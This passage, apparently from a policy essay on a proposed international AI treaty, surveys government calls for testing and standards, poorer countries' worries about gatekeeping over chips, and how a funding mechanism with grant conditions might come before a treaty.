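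Some governments are already discussing parts of such a treaty. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey called for a UN convention on AI in September 2026. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and Norway says 22 leaders supported it at the start, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. In a message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they can enter markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, allAfrica reports. A verifier could not measure compliance with principles alone, and 18 countries are too few to shut a determined supplier out of the world market.

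Poorer countries will also ask whether the treaty shuts them out. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that slowing advanced AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Withholding chips from countries without a testing office would be gatekeeping unless those countries first received the money to set one up. The Congolese prime minister linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, so some recipients may have something to bargain with, as China and India did in 1990.

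A fund could start before any treaty exists. Under its grant agreements, a treaty's duties could replace the matching grant conditions once the treaty takes effect, but a recipient country could reject the change and keep its old terms until the grant ends. Contributors would also have to accept the treaty's tests for AI in their own hospitals.
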